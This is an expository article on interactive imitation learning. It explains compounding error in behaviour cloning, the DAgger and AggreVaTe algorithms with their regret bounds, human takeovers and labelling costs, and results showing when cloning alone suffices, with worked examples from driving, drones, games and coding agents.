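# Interactive Imitation Learning and Human Takeovers: Correcting Agents Whose Errors Compound

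## Why an agent that copies an expert drifts off course

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by copying an expert. Engineers use it for tasks that people can do but find hard to spell out as rules, such as steering a car, flying a drone between trees or repairing a fault in a program. In an early landmark from the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer Carnegie Mellon University's NavLab vehicle from camera images. He also ran into a problem the field has worked on ever since. An agent that has only copied makes small mistakes, and these lead it into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more mistakes. Interactive imitation learning methods address this problem by keeping the expert involved while the agent practises. The expert either supplies the action the agent should have taken or takes over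 the controls.

### Policies, states and rollouts

A self-driving car that has to stay in its lane receives camera images and picks a steering angle several times a second. The agent's *policy*, nowadays usually a neural network, is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does next. The *state* is the situation the agent faces when it chooses, here the car's position and heading, the bend ahead and the traffic. The *expert* is the source of correct actions, which may be a human driver, a planning program or a stronger model, and the *learner* is the policy in training. A *rollout* is one drive from start to finish, and the *horizon*, written T, is the number of decisions in it. At five steering decisions a second, even a one-minute drive has a horizon of 300.

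The same terms fit a software agent, meaning a language model that fixes a bug by issuing commands. It opens files, edits them, runs tests and submits a patch. Each command is an action and the whole session is a rollout. In the experiments in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a rollout can run to 80 turns. The model receives the entire session so far before each command, so the state includes everything the agent has read, reasoned and typed, as well as the current contents of the files.

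*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to train either agent. Engineers record the expert's rollouts and split them into pairs of a state and the action the expert chose there. They then adjust the policy until its output in each recorded state is close to the expert's action. For a steering angle, training usually minimizes the squared difference between the policy's angle and the expert's. For a choice among separate options, such as the next word of a command, training raises the probability that the policy gives to the expert's choice. The expert takes no further part after the recording.

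Copying an expert takes little effort and often works well. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes cloning human driving logs as still the dominant way to train systems that turn sensor data directly into a driving plan. The weakness, according to the paper, is that logs of competent driving cover few states outside it.

### Training states and deployment states

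Suppose the cloned car errs only once in a hundred decisions on the roads where the human drove. Some errors are unavoidable. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists the usual causes, which include a network too small to reproduce the expert's choices, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors and inconsistent demonstrators. One wrong steering angle puts the car a little to the left of where the human would have been. The next camera image shows the lane from a position the human seldom occupied, so the training data contain few examples like it and the next angle is less reliable. That angle may push the car out further. Near the edge of the road, the recordings may not show how to get back, because a competent driver rarely goes there.

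Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and no example influences another. A program that sorts photographs meets this condition well enough because its label for one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next, but a driving policy violates it because each steering angle helps determine the next image. Cloning makes the error small on the states the expert visits, but driving performance depends on the error on the states the learner visits, which change whenever the policy changes. The difference between the two sets of states is called *covariate shift*, and the resulting growth of mistakes along a rollout is called *compounding error*.

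In an experiment with the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a simple linear model learned to map the screen image to the joystick position. When the model drove alone, the kart fell off three or four times a lap. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) rules out the familiar explanations. A linear predictor is adequate for this task, so the model was not too simple. Its error on examples held out from training was close to its training error, so it had not memorised its training laps. More data did not help either. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), which describes the original experiment, reports that extra laps by the human brought no improvement, because the laps were all much alike and contained little about recovering from a mistake.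 A cloned policy's held-out error gives no warning of this failure, because the held-out examples come from the expert's laps too.

In the same study, a learner copied a near-optimal planning program playing Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumped over an obstacle from some distance away, so its runs never showed Mario pressed against one. The cloned Mario often ended up in that position and stayed there. Training on more of the planner's runs did not help, because they lacked that position too.

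An agent's mistakes can also compound when its own past actions are among its inputs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to stop at a yellow light and receives its previous action as an input. A human who is braking at one instant is nearly always braking at the next, so repeating the previous action matches the recordings extremely well. When the policy brakes by mistake on the road, it receives that action as an input and keeps braking.

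A software agent is exposed to this feedback at every turn because its own earlier output makes up much of its state. If the learner opens the wrong file and starts to build a theory of the bug around it, its session record now contains misleading steps that a stronger model would rarely have taken, and every later command depends on that record. In one session that Lauffer and colleagues print, the learner looked for the bug for 29 turns without finding it. They also measured the difference between learner and expert sessions at each turn, and it grew over most of the session even though the learners had trained on the expert's own runs.

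### How much the mistakes can cost

Suppose a learner picks a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and each of the T decisions in a rollout has a cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010) show in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the learner's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

Until the learner makes its first mistake, it is in states that the expert would have reached, so the error rate ε applies. The chance of at least one mistake in T decisions is therefore at most Tε. A learner that makes no mistakes has the same cost as the expert, and one that makes a mistake can incur at most the full cost T. Multiplying that chance by that cost bounds the expected extra cost at T²ε. If mistakes did not affect later states, as in sorting photographs, the expected number of mistakes would be only Tε.

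The bound is tight, meaning that a cloned policy does this badly on some problems. In Ross and Bagnell's example, the learner's expected cost is (1 − εT) times the expert's cost, plus T²ε. One way to get this expression is to put all the learner's errors at the start. Since ε is an average over T decisions, a policy that errs only on its first decision can do so with probability Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy agrees with the expert in 99.9% of states but still has a 10% chance of getting the first decision wrong. If it can't recover, the expected extra cost is about 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only the step where it happened.

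A less contrived picture comes from predicting a sequence, in an example that Ross and colleagues credit to a 2006 workshop paper by Kääriäinen. The learner trains to predict the next item with the previous *correct* item as its input, and errs at rate ε. In use it receives its own previous prediction instead. Over T steps the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

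A two-symbol sequence produces exactly this formula. Suppose a string consists entirely of A's or entirely of B's, and a learner repeats the previous symbol but slips to the other one with probability ε, say one in a hundred. After a slip, it repeats the wrong symbol until it slips again. It is wrong at step t whenever it has slipped an odd number of times so far, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. Adding up these probabilities from step 1 to step T gives the formula.

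After many slips, the learner is as likely to be on the wrong symbol as on the right one. The first term, T/2, is the expected number of mistakes if its chances were even from the start. The middle term subtracts the mistakes it avoids by starting on the right symbol. The learner's advantage over a coin toss shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, here 0.98, at every step, and this term sums the remaining advantage over the steps. The sum includes step 0, before the learner has predicted anything, so the final 1/2 removes that step's contribution.

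With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the terms sum to 50 − 21.75 + 0.5, or about 28.75 mistakes. The learner would make only 1 mistake if mistakes did not affect later steps. The table gives the same calculation for other horizons with ε = 0.01.

| Horizon T | Chance of being wrong at the last step | Expected mistakes | Expected mistakes without feedback (Tε) | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.52 | 0.1 | 1 |
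| 50 | 31.8% | 9.4 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 43.4% | 28.75 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 49.1% | 75.9 | 2 | 400 |

Increasing the horizon fivefold, from 10 steps to 50, multiplies the mistakes by eighteen. Later the growth slows, because a learner that is already wrong half the time can't get much worse. The upper bound stops being informative well before then. At T = 200 it allows 400 mistakes, twice the number of steps. The quadratic growth is clearest when errors are rare. At ε = 0.0001, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 raises the expected mistakes from about 0.50 to about 1.98, nearly fourfold.

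### Why the worst case is not the usual case

A cloned policy does not always drift off course. Many work well in settings where a mistake fades instead of spreading. A car that drifts slightly on a wide, straight road may well be back in the middle a second later if the recordings include a few moments when the human drifted and corrected. Bagnell suggests reading T as an effective horizon, the length of time over which any one mistake can propagate, which may be far shorter than the rollout. According to Spencer and colleagues, the damage need not grow with the square of the horizon if the demonstrations reach, at least occasionally, every state that the learner will reach.

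How errors compound also depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. The quadratic bound counts each decision as either matching the expert or not. This works for a choice among a few buttons but poorly for a steering angle, because a learned angle never matches exactly. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the physical system is stable. For discrete actions, changing the training loss alone may be enough to remove the penalty for long horizons, according to the review of earlier work in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

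### Asking the expert about the learner's states

When mistakes do compound, the learner lacks information about what the expert would do in the states its own actions lead to. The direct remedy is to let the learner act, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert for the right action in each. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), by Goff, Hogan and colleagues at the driver-assistance company comma.ai, likewise argues that a driving policy has to train on the consequences of its own actions. Because practising on real roads is costly, they do this in simulation.

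Ross and colleagues proved that if the learner errs at rate ε on *its own* states, its expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where T is the horizon. Here u, the *recoverability*, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon. When a wrong action can't be corrected, as at a cliff edge, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

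The learner must also be able to learn the expert's answers from what it observes. In the A-and-B example, the learner sees only its own last symbol, so it can't tell that the symbol is wrong, however often someone supplies the right one. But a driver's camera shows the road edge, and a session record shows the failing test. In such cases, the expert's answers give the learner examples of recovery to copy, and DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is the standard procedure for collecting them.

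## Running the basic correction loop: DAgger

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues published in 2011, alternates between running the agent and retraining it. Later methods mostly change who acts or which states the expert has to label.

### One round, step by step

Round i runs as follows:

1. Set the policy that will act, π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. Here π* is the expert, π̂_i is the current learner and β_i is a number between 0 and 1.
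2. Run π_i from start to finish, usually several times, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for its action in every one of those states.
4. Add these pairs of state and expert action to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
5. Train the next learner, π̂_{i+1}, on the whole collection, with the same supervised training that behaviour cloning uses.

After the last round, the engineer keeps whichever learner does best on validation.

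Santana explains that the formula in step 1 describes a random choice at each decision, although it looks like an average of two actions. The system executes the expert's action with probability β_i and the learner's action otherwise. Averaging the actions could be disastrous, because if the expert would pass a tree on the left and the learner would pass it on the right, the average would steer into the tree.

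β decides only who acts. The expert labels every state in either case, so lowering β to zero saves no labelling. In the first round β is normally 1, which makes that round plain behaviour cloning. From then on the learner's actions influence which states enter the data, but the labels always come from the expert.

Validating a candidate policy requires fresh, labeled rollouts of that policy, to measure its disagreement with the expert on the states it reaches. Held-out examples from the pooled data come mostly from other policies' rollouts and can mislead, as held-out expert laps did for the cloned kart. Bagnell notes that taking the last policy is often simplest and good enough.

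### Why the earlier data stays

Suppose the second-round learner drives too close to the left edge of the track. Nearly every label from that round is "steer right", so a policy trained on that round alone would steer right everywhere, and the third round would show the opposite fault. Training on the earlier laps as well makes each new policy fit all the situations at once, which also keeps it from getting worse at those it already handled well.

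Three methods before DAgger addressed the same problem. Forward training, from Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper, trains a separate policy for each time step. The policy for step 5 trains on the states that the policies for steps 1 to 4 lead to, so it is tested on the kind of states it trained on. But a lap of 1,000 decisions would need 1,000 policies, and training can't stop before the last one. SMILe, from the same paper, starts with the expert in full control and shifts a little probability to a newly trained policy each round. The resulting mixture picks a policy at random for each decision, so it may pick one of the worse ones. SEARN, which Daumé, Langford and Marcu published in 2009, also mixes policies, but trains them on the estimated loss from each action instead of on agreement with the expert.

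### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with these mixtures on the two games in which cloning had failed. In the kart game, the linear learner's only input was the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. Each method received one lap of new data per round, about 1,000 labelled states. After 20 rounds, SMILe's policy still fell off the track about twice a lap. DAgger's policy, with β at 0 after the first round, almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. Every lap was on the same track, so the result shows recovery from mistakes more than general driving skill.

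The Super Mario Bros. experiment was a broader test because its stages were randomly generated. The planner had full access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw only features of the image and decided five times a second which of four buttons to press. Each round added 5,000 labelled states, and the score was the average distance Mario covered on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger beat SMILe and every SEARN setting tried. The SEARN setting that replaces the old policy outright each round was unstable, as the left-edge example would suggest.

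Mario also provided the most informative test of β. DAgger reached 2,980 units with β set to 0 after the first round and 3,030 with β halved each round. Halving probably did better because early learners acting without the expert got stuck against an obstacle and filled the data with near-copies of one state, whereas an occasional expert action freed Mario to reach others. The 50-unit gain is small, though, for the best of nine decay rates. When β shrank by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower, and performance was still improving when the experiment ended.

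The learner will eventually act alone, so the most useful training states are those it reaches without help. Even a few expert actions change which states it reaches. If the expert has a 5% chance of making each decision in a 100-step rollout, only about 0.6% of rollouts (0.95^100) contain no expert action. Under the slow schedule, the expert was still making 13.5% of decisions in round 20. Setting β to 1 in the first round and 0 afterward avoids this and leaves no decay rate to tune, and Ross and colleagues report that it often performs best. A fast decay makes sense when early learners get stuck or could do damage.

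The third task was reading handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous guess as an input for the next. The dataset had about 6,600 words and 52,000 characters, and the researchers used ten-fold cross-validation. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter as input, which amounts to cloning, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain is small, but words average only eight letters, so errors have little room to compound. The SEARN setting that had been unstable in Mario did almost as well as DAgger here, because the policy influences only a small part of its next input and the data changes much less between rounds than in Mario.

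### From disagreements to total cost

DAgger's guarantee has two parts. The first converts a learner's rate of disagreement with the expert into a cost for the whole task, and the second shows that the loop finds a learner with a low disagreement rate.

For the first part, let J be the expected total cost of a rollout, and let ε be the learner's rate of disagreement with the expert on the states the learner itself reaches, averaged over the T steps. Let hybrid k be a driver that uses the learner for the first k decisions and the expert for the rest, so hybrid 0 is the expert alone and hybrid T is the learner alone.

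Hybrids t − 1 and t differ in a single decision. Both reach step t with the learner in control, and both have the expert in control afterwards. At step t itself, one uses the expert's action and the other the learner's. If the two actions agree, the swap costs nothing. If they differ, the expert acts from then on, so the swap costs at most u, the recoverability. The expected cost of the swap is therefore at most u times ε_t, the learner's chance of disagreeing at step t. Adding up all T swaps gives

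J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u(ε_1 + … + ε_T) = J(expert) + uTε

A cloned policy's training error can't stand in for ε here, because the hybrids reach step t under the learner's control.

*On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) defines u for a task and an expert together. On the same road, u is larger for a clumsy expert who can't get the car back into its lane.

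With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the learner disagrees with the expert about once per rollout. If each mistake costs one unit and the expert can recover immediately, u = 1 and the bound adds 1 to the expert's cost. If the expert needs five steps to recover, at one unit each, the bound adds 5. If a single mistake can ruin the whole rollout, u = 100 and the bound adds 100, which equals cloning's quadratic bound T²ε and is also the highest cost a rollout can have. Since u is a maximum, one reachable state where a mistake is very costly makes u large, even if the learner rarely errs there, so the true cost can be far below the bound.

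### Why some round must produce a good learner

The second part borrows from online learning, the study of repeated decisions. In each round, a player picks a policy and then sees how much loss it incurs. The player's *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds. A *no-regret* method is one whose regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if the losses change unpredictably.

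In DAgger, the loss in round i is learner i's disagreement with the expert on the states that learner i reached. Retraining on all the data so far means picking the policy that would have done best across all those rounds, a strategy called follow-the-leader. For suitable losses this strategy has no regret, so the learners' average disagreement, each measured on its own states, exceeds that of the best fixed policy on the pooled data by at most a margin that shrinks with more rounds. At least one learner does at least as well as the average, and its disagreement rate on its own states is the ε used in the swapping argument.

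As Bagnell puts it, either the pooled data becomes too hard for any available policy to fit, or one of the learners imitates the expert well. Mixing in expert actions through β adds a term that vanishes as long as the average β over the rounds goes to zero.

The theorem's round count does not predict how many rounds DAgger needs in practice. The bound requires on the order of uT rounds with unlimited rollouts per round, and on the order of u²T² with only a handful. A kart lap has about 1,000 decisions, so even at u = 1 the bound requires roughly a thousand rounds in the first case and a million in the second, but the kart stopped falling off the track after 15.

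### Where the assumptions fail

The proof for follow-the-leader assumes a *strongly convex* loss, which is shaped like a bowl that curves upward in every direction. Such a loss has one best setting of the policy's parameters, and adding a new round of data to a large dataset shifts that setting only slightly. The linear models of 2011 satisfied this condition, but neural networks do not because their loss is not convex in the weights.

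Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt (2022), in *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning*, bound DAgger's regret without assuming convexity in the weights. If the policy class contains the expert and each retraining finds the exact optimum, DAgger's total regret stays below a constant however many rounds it runs. A large network may well come close to meeting the first condition. Exact retraining is harder to guarantee, though it is more plausible when the network can fit all the labels. The result helps explain why DAgger works with neural networks, but it doesn't guarantee success with any particular network.

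The bound is also weak when every policy in the class fits the pooled labels badly, because ε then stays high. This can happen even with a large class, since the learner may lack information the expert has. In Mario, for example, the expert was a planner that could read the game's internal state, and the learner could not. Lavington and colleagues show that in such cases, or when the class is too small, DAgger can swing back and forth between policies without its average regret shrinking. They add a penalty for moving far from earlier policies, and the penalized versions often did better in their experiments. Li and Zhang prove more broadly that when no policy in the class matches the expert, no method that picks its policies only from that class can guarantee that average regret, measured by counting disagreements with the expert, goes to zero. Their algorithms choose among random mixtures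 of policies instead.

DAgger can reach zero regret and still return a bad policy. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three left-or-right forks and only two possible policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at every fork, but if the robot has mistakenly gone right at the first, the expert's best choice at the other two is right. If the first learned policy is "always right", the expert labels each of its rollouts left, right, right, so every round of retraining returns "always right" again. "Always left" would do better if it were run, but on the states collected it is wrong at two of the three forks, while "always right" is wrong at only one. This happens only if the initial demonstrations are unlucky enough to produce "always right", and the probability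 of that shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

The remaining assumption, which doesn't depend on the use of networks, is that the expert can give the right action in every state the learner reaches. A planner that can simulate the game comes close to satisfying this assumption, but people often don't.

### Counting costs with AggreVaTe

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, which is a weakness when some mistakes are much worse than others. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's advice is to go straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a learner that drives off at once can agree with the expert almost all the time.

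Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), measures the cost of actions. For each rollout, the algorithm draws a random step t. The learner acts up to step t − 1, the system tries some action at step t, and the expert then takes over and finishes the run. Each run yields one training example, which records the state at step t, the step number, the action and the total cost from step t onwards. If the action sends the car over the cliff, that total includes the cost of the crash. As in DAgger, the algorithm pools the examples from all rounds. A simple way to train the policy is to fit a model that predicts the cost of each action, then choose the action with the lowest predicted cost.

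The guarantee no longer contains u. With enough rounds and data, the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most T times an average shortfall. The shortfall is how much more the best available policy's actions cost than the best possible actions, with the expert finishing the run in both cases. A rare mistake at a cliff edge therefore counts by its cost weighted by how often it happens, and harmless disagreements with the expert count for almost nothing.

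AggreVaTe gets only one example from a 100-step rollout, while DAgger gets 100 labels. AggreVaTe also requires someone who can score the outcome numerically, and trying random actions on a real vehicle is hazardous. When the system picks the trial action at random, the finite-data bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible actions. Ross and Bagnell suggest running DAgger first to get a reasonable policy, then refining it with AggreVaTe. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments.

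AggreVaTe can also fail when the expert is much better than any policy available to the learner. Suppose a short road runs along a narrow ledge and a longer one avoids it. The expert drives the ledge safely, so the measured cost of turning onto it is low. A learner that can't drive the ledge safely will still choose it and eventually fall, although it could have driven the longer road.

### What the loop asks of the expert

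In the basic loop, the expert has to give good advice without being in control. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) showed how hard this can be in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, where they trained a small drone to fly between trees. From the second round on, the drone flew itself while the pilot moved a joystick that only recorded labels. Because the drone did not respond to the joystick, the pilot turned too hard, and the learner could pick up the exaggeration. To give him feedback, the team added a line to the video image showing roughly where his current command would take the drone. The pilot also had trouble reacting in time to turns he had not chosen, so the team let him label recordings at a third of real speed. At that speed, ten minutes of flight take half an hour to label.

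With these repairs, the loop worked. Indoors, after three rounds on 11 obstacle layouts, the pilot no longer had to intervene. In dense forest, the drone averaged about 40 metres between failures of any kind, compared with about 80 for the pilot. The second-round policy was slightly worse than the first, and only the third was clearly better, which is a good reason to keep earlier policies and compare them.

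Laskey and colleagues measured the labelling problem. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each gave 20 demonstrations by remote control. They then gave 40 more and, for comparison, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts, in two rounds, from half-speed videos. Policies trained with the labels succeeded about 40% of the time, and those trained only on demonstrations about 60%. Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own remote-control movements through the labelling screen. The correlation between their labels and the original movements was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm. With ten people and one task, this is a pilot study, but the low correlations suggest that the labels themselves were part of the problem. The robot's mistakes also took it into positions that needed more complicated corrections, which were harder to learn.

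Even when the labels are good, labelling every state can take a lot of human time, depending on the expert. Twenty rounds of the kart game required about 20,000 steering labels, which is more than an hour of continuous steering at five labels a second. For Mario, a planner supplied five times as many labels without taking up anyone's time, and the handwriting data was already labelled.

Finally, DAgger requires a barely trained policy to act. The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a drone that hits a tree may be wrecked. The drone pilot could therefore take over or force a landing, so the data came only from the part of the flight he considered safe. According to the drone team, DAgger's guarantee still holds if some learnable policy can stay within the safe region. The pilot's interventions were a safety measure, and human-gated methods later made interventions the main source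 of corrections.

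## Deciding whether contact with the expert is worth its cost

The drone pilot needed half an hour to label ten minutes of flight, and the kart game took more than an hour's worth of steering labels. That effort is wasted if ordinary demonstrations would have produced an equally good policy. The theory long seemed to favour interaction, because cloning's worst-case total error grows with the square of the horizon, while DAgger's can grow more slowly. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can avoid this quadratic growth.

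### When demonstrations are enough

Their guarantee holds under four conditions:

- Training minimizes the *log loss*. For each recorded decision, this is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Added up over a demonstration, it measures how improbable the policy makes the expert's whole sequence of actions.
- The total reward of any rollout lies between 0 and some limit R.
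- The set of policies that training chooses from, Π, includes the expert's own policy.
- Π is limited in complexity. For a finite set, the measure is the logarithm of its size, ln |Π|. It stays about the same at any horizon if one network makes every decision, but it grows with the horizon if each time step has a policy of its own.

If the expert is also *deterministic*, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, then after n demonstrations the cloned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon T does not appear in this bound, but R can depend on it. For a software agent that earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, R is 1 whether the session takes 10 commands or 80. For a car that can earn up to 1 at every decision, R equals T, so the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, as it does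 for DAgger when the expert can recover from a mistake with little loss of reward.

If a policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a fraction p of rollouts, the chance that n demonstrations never reveal a disagreement is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). Collecting ln(|Π|/δ)/p demonstrations, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, is therefore enough to rule out every policy this bad with probability at least 1 − δ. For a thousand policies, p = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 990 demonstrations. The number is the same for rollouts of ten decisions and of a thousand, because one disagreement anywhere in a demonstration rules a policy out. With 95% probability, any policy that survives departs from the expert in less than 1% of rollouts, and each of those rollouts loses at most R.

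The learner and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement in a rollout is the same whichever of them is acting.

The quadratic bound T²ε is still correct. The older analysis used the demonstrations only to limit ε, the error rate per decision, so it needed one factor of T to convert ε into a bound on the chance of any error in a rollout. That factor is unnecessary because the demonstrations limit this chance directly. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a policy with ε = 0.001 can get the first of its 100 decisions wrong 10% of the time. Fifty demonstrations would reveal that fault with a probability of 99.5%.

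Counting disagreements works as well as the log loss here if training fits every demonstration perfectly. The log loss guarantee also holds when training is imperfect, and it covers *stochastic* experts, which may choose different actions in the same state. With a stochastic expert, a single mismatch no longer rules out a policy, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. Halving it then takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the agent can earn reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T².

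For both kinds of expert, Foster and colleagues construct small problems on which no method, interactive or not, can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. Their deterministic example has two states and two actions. It is a favourable case for DAgger because the expert can repair any mistake at a cost of 1. Interaction can still do better for particular sets of policies, for instance when each time step has its own policy.

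Foster and colleagues raised the horizon from 50 to 500 decisions for a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, and the clone's shortfall did not increase significantly. The shortfall did grow with length when a small language model had to close open brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the longer task requiring a more complex policy. The clone had the same network architecture as the expert in every test, so the third condition held by design.

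That condition often fails in practice, as it did in Mario, where the planner had information that the learner lacked. If the best available policy disagrees with the expert in some fraction of decisions, cloning that minimizes the number of disagreements can lose up to about RT times that fraction, so the possible loss again grows with rollout length.

Interaction can also help when an expert's behaviour is harder to copy than its corrections. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert chooses its first action by a complicated random rule, and the right second action can repair a poor first one. A cloned policy has to reproduce the rule, which takes many demonstrations. A DAgger learner can choose a poor first action and learn only how to repair it. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it gives a reason to ask for corrections that doesn't depend on a long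 horizon.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The counting argument relies on exact matches, which a learned steering angle never achieves. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* illustrates this with a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. From n exact samples, a learner can estimate such a function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case the estimate is never exactly right. Rounding the angles to a grid would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can grow along the rollout.

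A simplified version of the paper's argument uses a single number, the deviation from the expert's path. At each step, the system multiplies the deviation by either 1.1 or −1.1, using the same factor every time, and then adds the agent's action. The expert knows the factor's sign and keeps the deviation at zero, so its demonstrations don't reveal the sign. Suppose the learner's action is always k times the deviation. Each step then multiplies the deviation by k + 1.1 or k − 1.1, depending on the sign. For any k, at least one of these has an absolute value of 1.1 or more, so a small slip can grow 117-fold over 50 steps.

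Deviations in this example grow even if nobody acts, but the paper's main theorem covers systems in which they die out by themselves. It pairs two such systems with two experts, each of which stabilizes its own system but would destabilize the other. The experts' demonstrations look identical because they never show the direction in which the systems differ. A learner that does nothing is safe but fails to copy the expert. A learner that copies the demonstrations smoothly destabilizes one of the two systems, and its error grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T, a factor of about 131 at T = 100, until it reaches a ceiling. In simulations of this case, rollout error rose during training while validation loss fell, and random actions did better than every learned policy.

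The theorem applies to smooth policies whose randomness, if they have any, is the same in every state. When the system itself is unstable and has enough dimensions, any method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can suffer errors that double at every step, up to a ceiling, whatever kind of policy it produces.

These are worst cases. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but longer rollouts did not hurt the cloned policy. Cloning also provably avoids exponential error growth if the expert can recover from disturbances and its demonstrations vary enough to cover the states around its usual path.

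### Better demonstrations instead of a live expert

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that the two practices in its title, both common in robotics, can prevent errors from growing exponentially without anyone labelling the learner's states. The two practices suit different systems.

In *action chunking*, the policy predicts several actions from one observation, and the robot executes them all before observing again. This works when the system is *open-loop stable*, meaning that deviations fade if the planned actions continue unchanged. In the paired stable systems, errors grow only because the learner reacts wrongly to its own deviations. It does not react during a chunk, so the deviations have time to shrink. Fairly short chunks are enough to keep the error along the rollout within a fixed multiple of the error on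 the demonstrations, however long the rollout is.

Chunking protects against compounding errors only if the robot executes the chunk, so predicting eight actions and using only the first doesn't help. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded far more often when they executed slightly longer chunks. The usual way to make a robot arm open-loop stable is to have the policy choose target positions for the gripper while a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. Chunking failed badly in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that lacks this stability.

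*Noise injection* suits unstable systems. The expert chooses an action, the system adds a small random disturbance before executing it, and the recording keeps the undisturbed action. The next state is slightly off course, and the expert's next action shows how to get back. Because the noise and the learner's mistakes both enter through the actions, the noise tends to push the system in the same directions as the mistakes would. If the dynamics and policies are smooth and the expert can steer back from small disturbances, the error is guaranteed to grow at most in proportion to the horizon.

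Recording the disturbed actions as labels was catastrophic in HalfCheetah. If every demonstration contains noise, the expert's runs drift from its normal path, which can leave an error that no amount of data removes. The theorem therefore uses an equal mix of clean and disturbed demonstrations.

In HalfCheetah, a single round of data collection with enough noise did about as well as DAgger and DART, a method that adjusts the noise to the learner's errors. In the Humanoid task, poor rollouts by the learned policies sometimes hurt DAgger's performance, while plain noise worked reliably. However, the experts were trained networks in simulation, and random disturbances may be unacceptable on a robot doing delicate work. The paper also leaves open how much the learner would gain from extra rounds of interaction.

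### Experts who make mistakes

Foster and colleagues compare the learner with the expert as it is, mistakes included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, set the harder target of matching the expert as it would be without its mistakes. In their model, the expert follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each decision and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. This could describe a person who makes typos or a language model that samples an unlikely word.

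A demonstration of T decisions contains no noise with probability (1 − η)^T. If η is 1%, that is 82% for 20 decisions, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. In the worst case, one noisy action leads to states that the good policy never visits, and the rest of the demonstration contains no information about how to continue along the good policy's path. The number of demonstrations needed then grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(T+2), which is exponential in T and becomes impractically large once η is well above 1/T. This is true even if the good policy is deterministic and the learner knows the noise distribution exactly.

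In interactive learning, the learner acts and the expert's answers serve only as labels, so a wrong answer at step 5 does not change the state at step 6. Each answer still comes from the good policy with probability 1 − η. If the noise is known, the number of rounds needed is polynomial in the horizon T. It is at most proportional to T² ln |Π| / (s²(1 − η)²), where Π is the policy class and s is the difference the engineer will accept between the learner's rollouts and the good policy's.

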